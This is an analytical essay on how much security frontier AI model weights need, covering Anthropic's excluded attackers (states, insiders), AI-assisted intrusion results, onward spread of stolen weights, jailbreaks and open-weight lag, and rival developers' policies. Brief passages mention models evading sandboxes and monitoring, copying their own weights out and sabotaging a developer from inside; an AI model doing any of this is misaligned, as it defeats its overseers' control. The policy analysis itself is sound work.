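The second condition closely resembles Anthropic's description of groups able to develop novel attack chains. In 2025, Anthropic thought about ten private groups worldwide could do this. A little over a year later, one company was preparing to release a model it judged capable of something comparable.

How much a model would help a thief depends on the target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Astra was also hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection, with an average success rate of 52 percent compared with Sol's 51. Because a weight thief has to remain unnoticed while copying the weights, this lack of progress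 may matter more than Astra's gains in other skills.

AISI has since tested Astra on a harder network. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulation of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and this time planted no route for an intruder to find. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

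GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved AISI's hardest cybersecurity simulation, in results that AISI published on 1 December. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

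The test was easier than a real theft in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the standard Windows protections, and there was no security team to respond. A configuration error that AISI had missed also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to work to reach. But the NCSC thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

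The most important omission for the matching rule is that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. As with weapons, a model's own performance is not the same as the uplift it gives a person. The difference is probably smaller for intrusions, because a model can carry one out from a computer, while somebody still has to do the laboratory work for a biological weapon. A novice who only has to state a goal needs much less skill than one who has to follow a laboratory protocol.

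Some evidence comes from real attacks, but it is hard to interpret. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. The article doesn't identify the attackers, who may have been beginners using AI to do something they couldn't do before or professionals using it to save time.

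### What becomes of the ten groups

Anthropic did not explain how it had arrived at "about ten" or name the groups. The number also seemed low given RAND's 2024 survey, in which experts gave the class of attackers that includes criminal syndicates a good chance of finding and using a zero-day against an average technology company. Both judgments could be right if Anthropic meant the harder task of finding a whole chain of new weaknesses good enough to defeat its own defences. But the estimate assumed that groups would rely mostly on their own people, and it is unlikely to hold once a model can do much of that work.

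A small calculation shows why the number matters. Suppose that each group able to develop such attacks has a 2 percent chance of stealing a given model's weights in a year, and that their chances are independent (the figures are invented). With ten groups, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 percent

With a hundred groups it is about 87 percent. The new groups would probably be less capable than the original ten, so the real increase would be smaller. But they are also the most likely to be beginners in biology, whom the matching rule is supposed to keep away from the weights.

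If AI raises more groups to the level of the attackers that ASL-3 excludes, Anthropic's obligation depends on how one reads the exclusion. If "about ten" was a cap on the number of excluded groups, any additional group is in scope. ASL-3 security would then have to stop novel attack chains from almost everyone except states and the original ten, which is close to a state-level standard. The activation report of May 2025 instead excluded every actor at the level of an advanced persistent threat. On that reading, each gang that AI raises to this level drops out of scope, so Anthropic would have to defend against fewer attackers as the danger grows. Anthropic has not had to choose between these readings, because its 2026 policy no longer lists the attackers.

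The timing depends mostly on open-weight models. If the lag of 4 to 7 months held, an open model would match September's GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. Press accounts of the Zero Energy results report a similar official estimate that such abilities will reach open models in 2027, but they disagree about its source. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* attributes it to AISI, while Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* attributes it to Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief. Kimi K3 failed on the hardest exploits, which is a reason to expect a match late in the January to April range or after it.

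AI also improves only some of the attacker capabilities that RAND measured. A better model can find flaws and write software, but it can't give a gang the legal cover or trained agents that a government provides. Criminals will probably catch up with states in technical skill but remain behind in everything that requires a government.

### The defenders' reply

In 2025, Anthropic kept cyber operations under "ongoing assessment" and did not set a threshold for them. It said that stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary because defenders could use similar abilities. It had not assumed that defensive uses would similarly offset the risk from CBRN weapons.

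There is evidence that models also help defenders. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* describes Aardvark, an OpenAI system that scans code, proposes fixes and has found previously unknown flaws in open-source projects. By May 2025 Anthropic was already using Claude to help review routine changes to its code. Even Zero Energy partly supports the defenders' side, because a company that can find a hidden route through its own network for $168 can close it before a thief finds it.

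The argument is also stronger for an AI developer than for most organisations. A hospital may have to wait for access to the best models and then find somebody to act on the results. A developer has its newest model months before any open-weight equivalent exists, and it has the engineers to use it. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a window in which defenders can prepare, and developers benefit from it first.

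But defenders still have to fix the flaws they find. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities in exposed systems within hours, not days, and to disconnect old systems that they can't patch or monitor. A developer also depends on cloud providers and software suppliers, whose fixes it can't hurry. A count of discovered flaws shows that the defenders' tools work, but not that fewer thieves get in. Better evidence of that would have to come from tests in which attackers face a live security team. AISI has said it is adding active defences to its simulations.

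Detection is the defenders' best remaining advantage. Haigh expects that attacks like the one on Zero Energy would be detectable, and Irregular's flat scores for evasion support that expectation. But detection helps only if somebody reacts in time. Some controls also work even when the defender is less skilled than the intruder. Anthropic designed its limits on outgoing data to help even after an attacker had broken into much of the rest of its systems, so a thief using AI would still have to copy the weights slowly or remove the limits unnoticed.

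## How weights and capabilities reach people other than the thief

A government that steals a model but gains nothing from it does no extra harm, as long as nobody else ever gets a copy. Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to test whether a model would help the states it left out of scope, but not to consider who else might later run the stolen weights. If stolen weights tend to spread, a thief who gains nothing from a model can be as dangerous as one who needs it badly. Anthropic's treatment of its own staff raises the same problem, because an employee with no interest in weapons could publish the weights, making them available to people who want weapons.

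### Gifts, sales, leaks and second thefts

A government could give the weights to an ally or to an armed group it sponsors, as governments already do with rockets and drones. Weights given to help a militia with hacking or propaganda would also include the model's knowledge of virology.

Officials could also sell a model, with or without their government's approval. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands, where he had worked. Pakistan used them for its bomb programme, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. People still dispute how much the Pakistani government knew. Khan's best-known customers were governments, as one would expect, because a buyer needs an industrial base to use centrifuges, whereas a buyer of model weights needs only enough computing power to run them.

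Stolen weights can leak or be stolen again even if no one in the government that took them wants them to spread. Someone might leave a copy on an unprotected server, a contractor might take one home, or another country's hackers might break in. An intelligence service that is good at breaking into networks isn't necessarily good at protecting its own. The risk grows with the number of people who handle the model. A ministry that runs it in one guarded building may need very few people. A government that stole the model to help its software companies has to give those companies access, and if it hands over the weights themselves, it relies on the security of every company that gets them.

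### How small a chance of transfer matters

In the risk formula for each attacker, the term *t* stood for the extra harm done by people who receive the weights from the thief. One can split it into the chance *q* that the weights reach such people while the model is still useful, and the extra harm *H* they would then do. For a state that makes no harmful use of the model itself:

risk from the state = *p* × *q* × *H*

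In the earlier invented example, the state had a 30 percent chance of stealing the weights in a year, and the risk from criminals was 1.0 (a 1 percent chance of 100 units of harm). If the state's stolen copy has a probability *q* of reaching people who would also add 100 units of harm, the risk from the state is 0.30 × *q* × 100, or 30*q*. This equals the risk from criminals when *q* is one in thirty, or about 3.3 percent.

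The 100 units cancel out when both groups would do the same harm, so the break-even chance is the ratio of the two chances of theft. If better defences cut the criminals' chance of success from 1 to 0.1 percent without slowing the state, the total risk falls, but the break-even chance also falls, to about one in three hundred. As the lower tier of security gets better at stopping the thieves Anthropic designed it for, a larger share of the remaining risk comes from those it wasn't designed to stop.

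The break-even figure depends heavily on the assumptions. A copy that anyone could download would reach far more people than one gang, so *H* might be several times larger. If *H* is 500 units, a 0.7 percent chance of transfer is enough to break even. But a gift to a single militia with no laboratory might add much less than 100 units. The chance of transfer also accumulates for as long as the state holds a useful copy, and 1.1 percent a year comes to about 3.3 percent over three years.

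Nobody can measure *q* directly, because there is no publicly documented case of a state stealing a frontier model. But 3.3 percent is a low threshold, so anyone who dismisses onward transfer needs fairly strong evidence that states keep what they steal to themselves.

### The leak of American hacking tools

The best-known case of a state losing control of a dangerous digital capability began in August 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers started publishing hacking tools that researchers traced to the US National Security Agency. How the group got them is not publicly known. In April 2017 it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. On 12 May somebody launched WannaCry, a self-spreading program that used EternalBlue to lock people's files and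 demand a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the health trusts in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

The NSA had strong reasons to keep EternalBlue secret and more experience of keeping secrets than almost any other organisation. It lost the tool anyway, and a worldwide attack followed less than a month after the tool was published. This is good evidence that *q* isn't zero even for a very capable holder, but weaker evidence about how large *q* is, because we don't hear about the tools that stayed secret.

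The case applies only partly to model weights. To use an exploit, a spy agency has to send it to the target, where somebody may capture it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that an espionage group widely linked to China had used versions of NSA tools since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt them from network traffic it recorded during an attack. But a government can use a stolen model for years without the weights leaving the building, and terabytes of weights are harder to carry off than a small program.

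EternalBlue also did its damage automatically on any computer without the fix, whereas somebody who gets a model still has months of laboratory work to do. The most harmful users of the leaked tool were probably governments. Weeks after WannaCry, attackers used EternalBlue again in NotPetya, which Western governments attributed to Russian military intelligence. The episode therefore shows a capability moving from one state to others more clearly than it shows one reaching amateurs. Spread between states still matters for weapons, because a state starting its first weapons programme might gain a lot from a model that another state stole.

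Weights are worse than exploits in one respect, because help with a biological weapon has no fix comparable to a software patch. Microsoft could fix the flaw that EternalBlue used, and each computer with the fix was safe from that exploit.

### The spread of LLaMA

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download a copy. Meta asked websites to take copies down, with little effect. Within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops, and a team at Stanford had trained one to follow instructions for less than $600.

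A model from the French company Mistral leaked in a similar way in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer. In both cases the weights probably leaked through someone with legitimate access, which doesn't seem to have required advanced hacking.

These leaks show how quickly weights can spread and how little the developer can do about it afterwards. They are weaker evidence about harm. Meta released LLaMA's successor openly in July 2023, so it can't have thought the leak of the first version very dangerous. The leaked models were also small. The largest LLaMA would fit on an ordinary external drive, while a frontier model now takes terabytes of storage and a rack of specialised chips to run at a useful speed. Most people who downloaded a stolen frontier model couldn't run it, but one person with rented chips could run it for thousands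 of others, so the expense limits the number of hosts more than the number of users.

### Why a state might keep a stolen model to itself

A government that steals a model has several reasons not to share it. Its advantage over rivals lasts only while they don't have the same model. If a copy turns up elsewhere, the developer learns of the theft and fixes the vulnerability, so the government loses its chance to steal the next model. It may also face sanctions or retaliation. And a government that helps an armed group with a contagious disease can't be sure the disease won't reach its own cities.

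The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that nobody has reported a serious attempt to steal model weights. He suggests that would-be thieves may be holding back because a theft might work only once, or may already have stolen weights and be keeping them out of general use for the same reason. If he is right, the lack of leaked frontier models is weak evidence of how many a state has stolen, though it would be mildly reassuring about what states do with the models they steal.

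These reasons make a deliberate gift or sale unlikely, but they do much less to prevent a leak or a second theft. The NSA had most of the same reasons to keep EternalBlue secret, and the exploit still leaked. The reasons also weaken over time, because once the government has stolen a newer model, it has less to lose by sharing the old one or guarding it carelessly. If the old model is by then no better than what anyone can download, its spread hardly matters. The dangerous period is when the government no longer values the old model much but the model would still help an amateur.

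The chance of deliberate transfer to terrorists is probably well below 3.3 percent. It is hard to be confident that the chance for all the routes together is that low for a model that several agencies and companies use.

### The employees Anthropic left out

Anthropic's exclusion of insiders depends even more on what happens after a theft. Before 14 May 2025, its policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised. On its website, Anthropic described this as "a minor revision, amending a footnote".

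Excluding a foreign state also justifies excluding employees who work for it. If the state would gain nothing from the weights and would keep them to itself, it makes no difference whether it gets them by hacking or by recruiting an engineer. Excluding everyone else with access needs a separate argument, because a disgruntled engineer acting alone is a non-state actor. He may also be the kind of person the lower weapons threshold describes, with a technical degree and no training in biology. The inclusive half of the matching rule would require Anthropic to protect the weights from him.

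Anthropic left the insider out because it argued that a universal jailbreak is more likely than a theft to give many people an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal the weights. These reasons concern how likely such a theft is and how much it adds to the total risk. They don't show that the insider would gain little from the model, so Anthropic wasn't applying the matching rule when it excluded him.

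### Jailbreak or theft

A single published copy of the weights could reach as many people as a jailbreak. Anthropic wrote in its report on activating ASL-3 that stolen weights would give the thief "persistent and unfettered access".

Anthropic is probably right that a jailbreak is more likely. By May 2025 its paid bug hunters and other testers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and it had hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for more. But a jailbreak is usually less useful to whoever has it. Anthropic reported that experts needed significant effort to find a universal jailbreak, and that some jailbreaks made the model much less capable. It aimed to strengthen its classifiers against a new jailbreak within days to weeks. Anyone using a jailbreak is also still a customer, so Anthropic can cut them off.

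The risk from a jailbreak or a theft depends partly on how long people can use the unguarded model. As a rough comparison, suppose a jailbreak works for two weeks before Anthropic fixes it, while a stolen model that somebody publishes stays ahead of every freely available model for four months, or about 17 weeks. If equal numbers of people used each, the published model would provide more than eight times as many weeks of unguarded use, so jailbreaks would have to be more frequent than published thefts by the same factor to create the same risk. They may well be, but showing that jailbreaks are "more likely" doesn't establish that the difference is that large.

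Insider theft could still be a large enough risk to guard against even if jailbreaks create most of the danger. If Anthropic's classifiers make jailbreaks rare, theft becomes a larger share of the remaining risk, and people who want access without safeguards have more reason to look for an employee who can supply it.

### How many insiders

The other reason, that few employees could steal the weights, depends on how many people have access, which Anthropic didn't publish. Suppose each person with access has a one in ten thousand chance (an invented figure) of leaking the weights in a given year, independently of the others. With 100 people, the chance of at least one leak is about 1 percent, the same as the criminals' chance of theft in the example above. With 3,000 people, it is about 26 percent, close to the state's chance.

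A single leaker can expose even an intelligence agency's secrets. In 2017 WikiLeaks published details of a large collection of CIA hacking tools. Joshua Schulte, a programmer who had worked on such tools at the agency, had taken the files, and an American court sentenced him to 40 years in prison in 2024. He could give other people information about the tools without benefiting from the tools himself.

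Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised the change almost immediately. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025), he wrote that Anthropic had "quietly weakened" its requirements about a week before it announced the ASL-3 protections. He pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many employees the exclusion covered, because Anthropic had defined sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights" without explaining the phrase. He thought the exclusion might cover a high fraction of staff if the phrase meant any access beyond a tightly restricted interface.

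Greenblatt also argued that excluding insiders weakens protection against outsiders, since criminal hackers commonly take over employees' accounts. Anthropic could fairly answer that criminals who use stolen accounts are still in scope. Its two-person rule for access to the weights defends against this kind of attack. But a company that doesn't have to stop its own engineers has less reason to find out what an intruder could do with an engineer's account. Greenblatt added that employees often judge their company's security by how easily they could steal the weights themselves, and that the exclusion makes it harder for them to complain if they could do so easily.

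Greenblatt wrote that other actors might steal an increasingly valuable model for reasons unrelated to weapons, and that it could then spread widely. He was not alarmed about Claude Opus 4 in particular. He had some sympathy for the view that security mattered little at this weapons threshold, and he thought other companies' commitments were worse. He was more bothered by the timing, because if Anthropic already met the old standard, it was unclear why the company changed that standard days before the launch. He did list several ways Anthropic might have remained compliant throughout.

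Other criticism at the launch concerned promises about the next tier. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released Opus 4 without meeting a requirement from its original policy. Obsolete later added that Anthropic's version history linked to a marked-up document showing the change. Both complaints were partly about how hard it was for outsiders to notice such changes.

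Later in 2025, Anthropic employees defended the exclusion in an argument about cloud companies. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the policy promised protection from corporate espionage teams, but copies of Claude were in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A team at one of those companies with a senior executive's backing would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. He thought an attempt was unlikely, with about a 6 percent chance for the three companies over the following year, but he found no exception in the policy that covered it.

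Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended its ASL-3 protections to every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. According to Habryka, Clinton then said that the May revision dealt with the concern. A colleague who posted as Holden agreed that the scenario was out of scope, because people with authorised access at a partner company could count as insiders too. Habryka estimated that this reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Holden doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. He said he had asked around but still wasn't sure why Anthropic had worded the definition that way.

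That exchange is the clearest evidence that the "relatively small number" was never firmly defined. People who help run the policy and careful readers can disagree by a factor of thirty about how many people count as insiders, so the claim that insiders are few is not very informative.

Holden defended the substance better. At this level of ability he worried mainly about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and he thought security that stopped "most opportunistic attackers" would contain the threat. Stopping people with authorised access is difficult, and a company has its own commercial reasons to keep that group small and vet it. This reasoning also helps explain why Anthropic's 2026 recommendation for the lower weapons threshold mentions only opportunistic theft. The argument is sound if terrorists can get the weights only by stealing them, but not if somebody else publishes them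 first.

Anthropic's current policy doesn't define insiders and makes no recommendation about them at either weapons threshold. But at the threshold for automated research, it says that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe, and that controls should extend to the chief executive. Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI systems search the records for worrying behaviour by staff. These measures would help against a weapons leak too.

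### Unguarded access without a theft

Theft matters less if people can get the same help in other ways. From May 2025 to April 2026, for example, Anthropic didn't run its bioweapon classifiers on traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to the models without these classifiers. Outside vendors vetted them, and by Anthropic's account many of the vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors".

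This happened while Anthropic was excluding insiders on the ground that a jailbreak was the most likely way for large numbers of people to use its models without safeguards. Tens of thousands of people had access without blocking classifiers, and none of them needed a jailbreak or a theft to get it. This access wasn't the same as having the weights, because Anthropic still ran the models and could end it, as it eventually did. But for a would-be poisoner, applying for contract work would have been much easier than breaking into a company with ASL-3 security. The lower tier of security can't reduce risk by much while an easier route stays open.

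Capabilities can also spread through distillation, in which someone trains a second model on the first one's answers without needing access to its weights. In 2024 Anthropic called distillation a concern for more capable models, and its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers it as one of seven kinds of misuse.

A distilled copy is usually an imperfect substitute for the original model. It is strongest on the kinds of questions its makers asked the original, and classifiers that block answers about pathogens also keep those answers out of the copy's training data. General skill at scientific reasoning is harder to withhold. If the makers release the copy openly, others gain its capabilities without anyone stealing the original's weights.

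| Route | What the user gets | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak | The developer's own model, sometimes working less well | Watch for it, fix the weakness and close accounts |
| Distillation | An imitation, better in some subjects than others | Close accounts, but not recall the imitation |
| Another company's open-weight model | A model some months behind the best | Nothing |
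| Stolen weights that somebody publishes | The full model, without classifiers or monitoring | Ask websites and data centres to remove copies |

### The time that protection buys

Open-weight models limit how long a closed model's capabilities stay exclusive. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. That summer AISI estimated that the lag in cyber skills was four to seven months. Once an open model gives amateurs the same help as a closed one, stealing the closed one adds almost nothing to what they can do.

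Let *L* be the number of months between the completion of a closed model and the release of an equally capable open one, and let *s* be the month in which somebody steals and publishes the closed model. If the extra harm builds up at a steady rate of *h* per month, then

extra harm ≈ *h* × (*L* − *s*) if *s* is less than *L*, and zero afterwards

If the lag is four months, a theft in the first month leaves three months of extra danger, and a theft in the fifth month leaves none. The relevant lag is somewhat longer than published estimates suggest. Those estimates usually compare release dates, but a developer's weights are already worth stealing during the weeks or months of testing before release.

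The formula applies to every tier of security. Once an open model catches up, the state's copy is no longer dangerous to pass on, but criminals also gain nothing from a theft. This weakens the case for ASL-3 as well as for anything stronger, at least for help with weapons. Anthropic's 2025 policy would still have kept the obligation in place, because it compared models with what was available on the internet in 2023. A developer that compared them with what is available now could argue for relaxing each model's security after a few months.

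The same reasoning strengthens the case for security before an open model catches up. If classifiers work and no open model is good enough, stolen weights may be the only way for an amateur to get unguarded help at that level. Protecting a model is also only useful for its first few months, so a developer has to build better defences in advance. If it waits for a test to show that a model is dangerous and then spends a year building them, it will finish too late. The defences remain useful after the model goes out of date because they also protect the next one, and a leading developer nearly always has a model that is ahead of the open ones.

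In Anthropic's threat model, an attacker may take up to a year to make a weapon. If an equally good open model is coming in four months, a theft mostly lets the attacker start four months earlier. Preventing the theft saves few lives if nothing else changes in that time, but it could save many if companies that make synthetic DNA use the delay to screen their orders better, or if health agencies get better at detecting outbreaks.

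The lag may also be much longer for dangerous biology than for general ability. A company that releases weights can leave virology papers out of the training data, or hold back a model that does too well in a weapons test. Anthropic argues that open and closed models should face the same tests, that the results should determine whether open models pose a greater risk, and that such a system would have to include China. It also thinks new training methods may make open models safer. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic and says open-weight models presumably can't meet the standard Anthropic recommends for the lower weapons threshold.

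If governments enforced that standard and he is right, no open model would legally catch up, and keeping closed weights secret would matter for years instead of months. A thief who published a closed model would then undo the restriction for everyone. Strong security therefore matters more if governments succeed in restricting open models than if developers release comparable weights every few months.

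## Other dangerous capabilities in the same weights

A government that steals a model could do a lot of harm even if it learns nothing new about biological or chemical weapons and never leaks a copy. The same weights may also help it with hacking, military planning or AI research. A weapons threshold is therefore enough to decide how much security a model needs only if none of the model's other capabilities call for more.

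### The most demanding capability

A developer can treat each subject differently when people use a model through its website. It can block questions about growing viruses and answer questions about tax law. It can't divide up the weights in the same way, so their security has to be good enough for whichever capability needs the most protection. If capability *c* on its own would call for security tier *T*(*c*), then

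tier for the model = the highest *T*(*c*) among all its capabilities

This works because the tiers are cumulative.

The highest single tier may still be too low, because an attacker's gains from different capabilities add up. In the earlier invented example, a state with a 30 percent chance of stealing the weights posed as much risk as the criminals once its own use added about 3.3 units of harm. Suppose help with weapons, hacking and AI research would each add 1.2 units. A developer that tested each capability separately would exclude the state every time, because each gain is well below 3.3. But together they add 3.6 units. The risk from the state is then 0.30 × 3.6, or about 1.1, which is slightly more than the risk from the criminals.

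Capabilities can also make each other more dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the example of a model that is good at hacking and can also work alone for long periods. Such a model might get around the sandboxes (sealed test environments) and monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control all the other risks. A state that steals a model good at hacking can also use it to try to steal the next one, so a theft that adds nothing to the state's biological capabilities this year could raise the chance of a more harmful theft next year.

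### What a state would want the weights for

The governments with the best weapons laboratories evidently expect to gain from AI models in other ways. The United States has plenty of weapons scientists, yet in July 2025 its Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each for national security work. The contracts show only what officials hoped to gain, but a rival government that can't buy the same service has an obvious reason to steal the models.

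The US government has also treated weights as strategic goods. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. In May, days before companies had to comply, the next administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

A state that stole a model could use it to sort intercepted messages, plan its army's supplies, or find flaws in foreign networks. The model could also help the state's AI companies catch up. The state would avoid the cost of training, but the time saved may matter more, since its own companies might have needed a year to build such a model.

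Only part of this strategic value matters to a developer that follows the matching rule strictly. A foreign ministry that translates documents faster isn't harming anybody, but a more capable cyber or military force has a greater "ability to do harm", the phrase Anthropic used when it excluded states in 2025.

### Anthropic's thresholds for AI research

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2024) already covered one such capability, AI research. It set a single threshold, which a model could reach either by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher or by dramatically speeding up AI progress. At that threshold, Anthropic required at least ASL-3 security and expected to need protection from states, especially if progress sped up dramatically.

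In March 2025 Anthropic split its AI R&D threshold in two. AI R&D-4 covered automating the work of an entry-level researcher and required ASL-3 security. AI R&D-5 covered dramatic acceleration and required at least ASL-4. That requirement was firmer than the one for CBRN-4, where Anthropic said only that it expected to require ASL-4.

Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration by the growth of effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. It estimated that from 2018 to 2024 computing power grew 4.2 times a year, training algorithms became 2.8 times as efficient, and later refinements to trained models added a further factor of 3:

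4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35 times a year

A model would cross AI R&D-5 if two years of such growth happened in one, which is 35², or roughly 1,000 times.

These pairings may not follow the matching rule. An automated AI researcher is most useful to somebody with thousands of chips to run experiments on, so an extremist cell or a ransomware gang would gain much less from one than a state or a large company would. Under the matching rule, security at the lower threshold should therefore have been aimed mainly at states and companies. ASL-3 covered corporate espionage, as well as many thieves who couldn't have made much use of an automated researcher. But it left out states that target Anthropic specifically, even though they could have made good use of one.

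Anthropic described the danger differently in May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders. It wrote that the threat models for the AI R&D-4 threshold "generally do not depend on model weight theft" and instead involve AI systems sabotaging the company from inside. If so, it is unclear why crossing that threshold called for better protection against thieves.

One likely reason is that defences take a long time to build. Anthropic aimed to be close to ASL-3 security even earlier, by the time its models could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Better security could also stop a model from copying its own weights out of the company, which Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) mentions as a benefit in connection with its own research thresholds. Neither reason depends much on whom the model would help.

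At AI R&D-5, the policy called for keeping states out, which agrees with the matching rule because states would gain a great deal. But the reason Anthropic gave in 2024 was that AI and its risks might grow rapidly and unpredictably. Anthropic didn't compare what different thieves would gain. Its reasoning is closer to basing security on the worst possible harm, because anyone with enough chips could use the stolen model to build something much more dangerous.

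Anthropic's current threshold seems to rest on both safety and strategic concerns. A company or country that wants to protect its lead would guard its weights even from a friendly government with strict AI safety rules. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends that developers under a credible safety regime need not treat each other as threats, so it isn't simply protecting a lead. But it also defines the threshold by fields in which fast progress could disrupt "the global balance of power", which is a strategic concern.

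The 2026 threshold is also a poor measure of what a thief would gain. In July, Anthropic clarified that it would not count AI progress as dramatically accelerated if the overall pace was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. If progress would have fallen to half its old rate without these tools, but they keep it at the old rate, Anthropic would count no acceleration. Yet a state without the tools, progressing at half the old rate, would double its pace by stealing them. The definition is reasonable for detecting runaway progress, which is why Anthropic chose it, but the same threshold also triggers the SL4 recommendation. A model could still cross the threshold the other way, by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

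The 2026 threshold lists energy, robotics and weapons development, along with AI, as examples of fields in which automated research could be dangerous. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research, reasoning that models are probably strongest there and that it is easier to assess. A model that could do most of the work of a missile laboratory would cross the threshold as written, but Anthropic has not announced a test that would detect this.

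### Hacking ability without a threshold

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyber operations, so even very strong hacking ability would not have required better security for a model. Anthropic promised to test models, consult experts and consider releasing strong ones in stages or to selected users, but none of this would affect someone who stole the weights. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 dropped cyber operations altogether, without an explanation.

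States might gain more from a stolen hacking model than most criminals would. An intelligence service already has targets, trained operators, and legal protection at home, and it can afford to run thousands of copies. Labour is one of the main limits on how many networks a service can attack, and the model supplies it, so the argument that states gain little because they already have experts is weak here. A developer that thinks this extra harm is small needs to explain why, and a test of whether the model helps with biological weapons can't show that it is.

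### How others choose a level

Such policies are now common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the policies of 12 developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. These policies differ a good deal in how they connect a capability to an attacker.

Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each capability threshold, which it calls a "critical capability level", and gives a reason each time. Its own Security Level 2+ (SL2+) adds some protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. At its CBRN threshold, a model gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind recommends SL2+ there because the people the model would help most are unlikely to be as good at theft as RAND's OC3 groups, which include crime syndicates. This reasoning follows the matching rule almost exactly. It relies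 mostly on the dangerous users being bad at stealing weights, and leaves out how much a state would gain.

Google DeepMind reasons differently about its cyber threshold. It accepts that such a model "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors", but still recommends only SL2+. It argues that automated defences and changes in how society behaves could limit the damage after a theft, so stronger security isn't worth the harm to innovation. This departs from the matching rule, under which security should stop everyone the model would meaningfully help. Google DeepMind also seems too optimistic about timing. People can respond to a theft only if they know about it, and a state has every reason to keep the theft secret. Defenders could still prepare in advance, with the same model or an equally good one, but then the argument depends on how quickly they act.

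For AI research, Google DeepMind recommends SL3 once a model has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 once it can fully replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities at about the same cost. It recommends only SL3 at the lower threshold because it expects the speed-up to come from models built into a company's workflows, so the weights alone would be less useful to a thief. This is a good point about uplift, and Anthropic's policy has nothing like it. Google DeepMind recommends SL4 at the higher threshold because it worries that anyone with the weights and enough computing power could soon build far more capable systems.

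These levels bind Google DeepMind only loosely. It may decide that other security is adequate, for example because it matches what competitors apply to similar models, or that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. It also says the recommendations will be effective only if the whole field follows them. Matching competitors makes sense if a thief would settle for the least protected model, but it could also keep every company's security at the same low level. A commentary on the update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes SL2+ but objects that the company still relies on its own judgment, with limited outside accountability.

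OpenAI requires the same security controls for any model that reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, regardless of which actors the model would help. These controls include strict limits on access, several layers of defence and outside audits. OpenAI says they protect against "external and internal adversaries" but doesn't say how capable those adversaries are. At the Critical threshold in any of the three categories, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified a sufficient standard. The biology thresholds distinguish models that help novices (High) from models that help experts (Critical), but OpenAI doesn't use this distinction to decide which thieves its security should stop.

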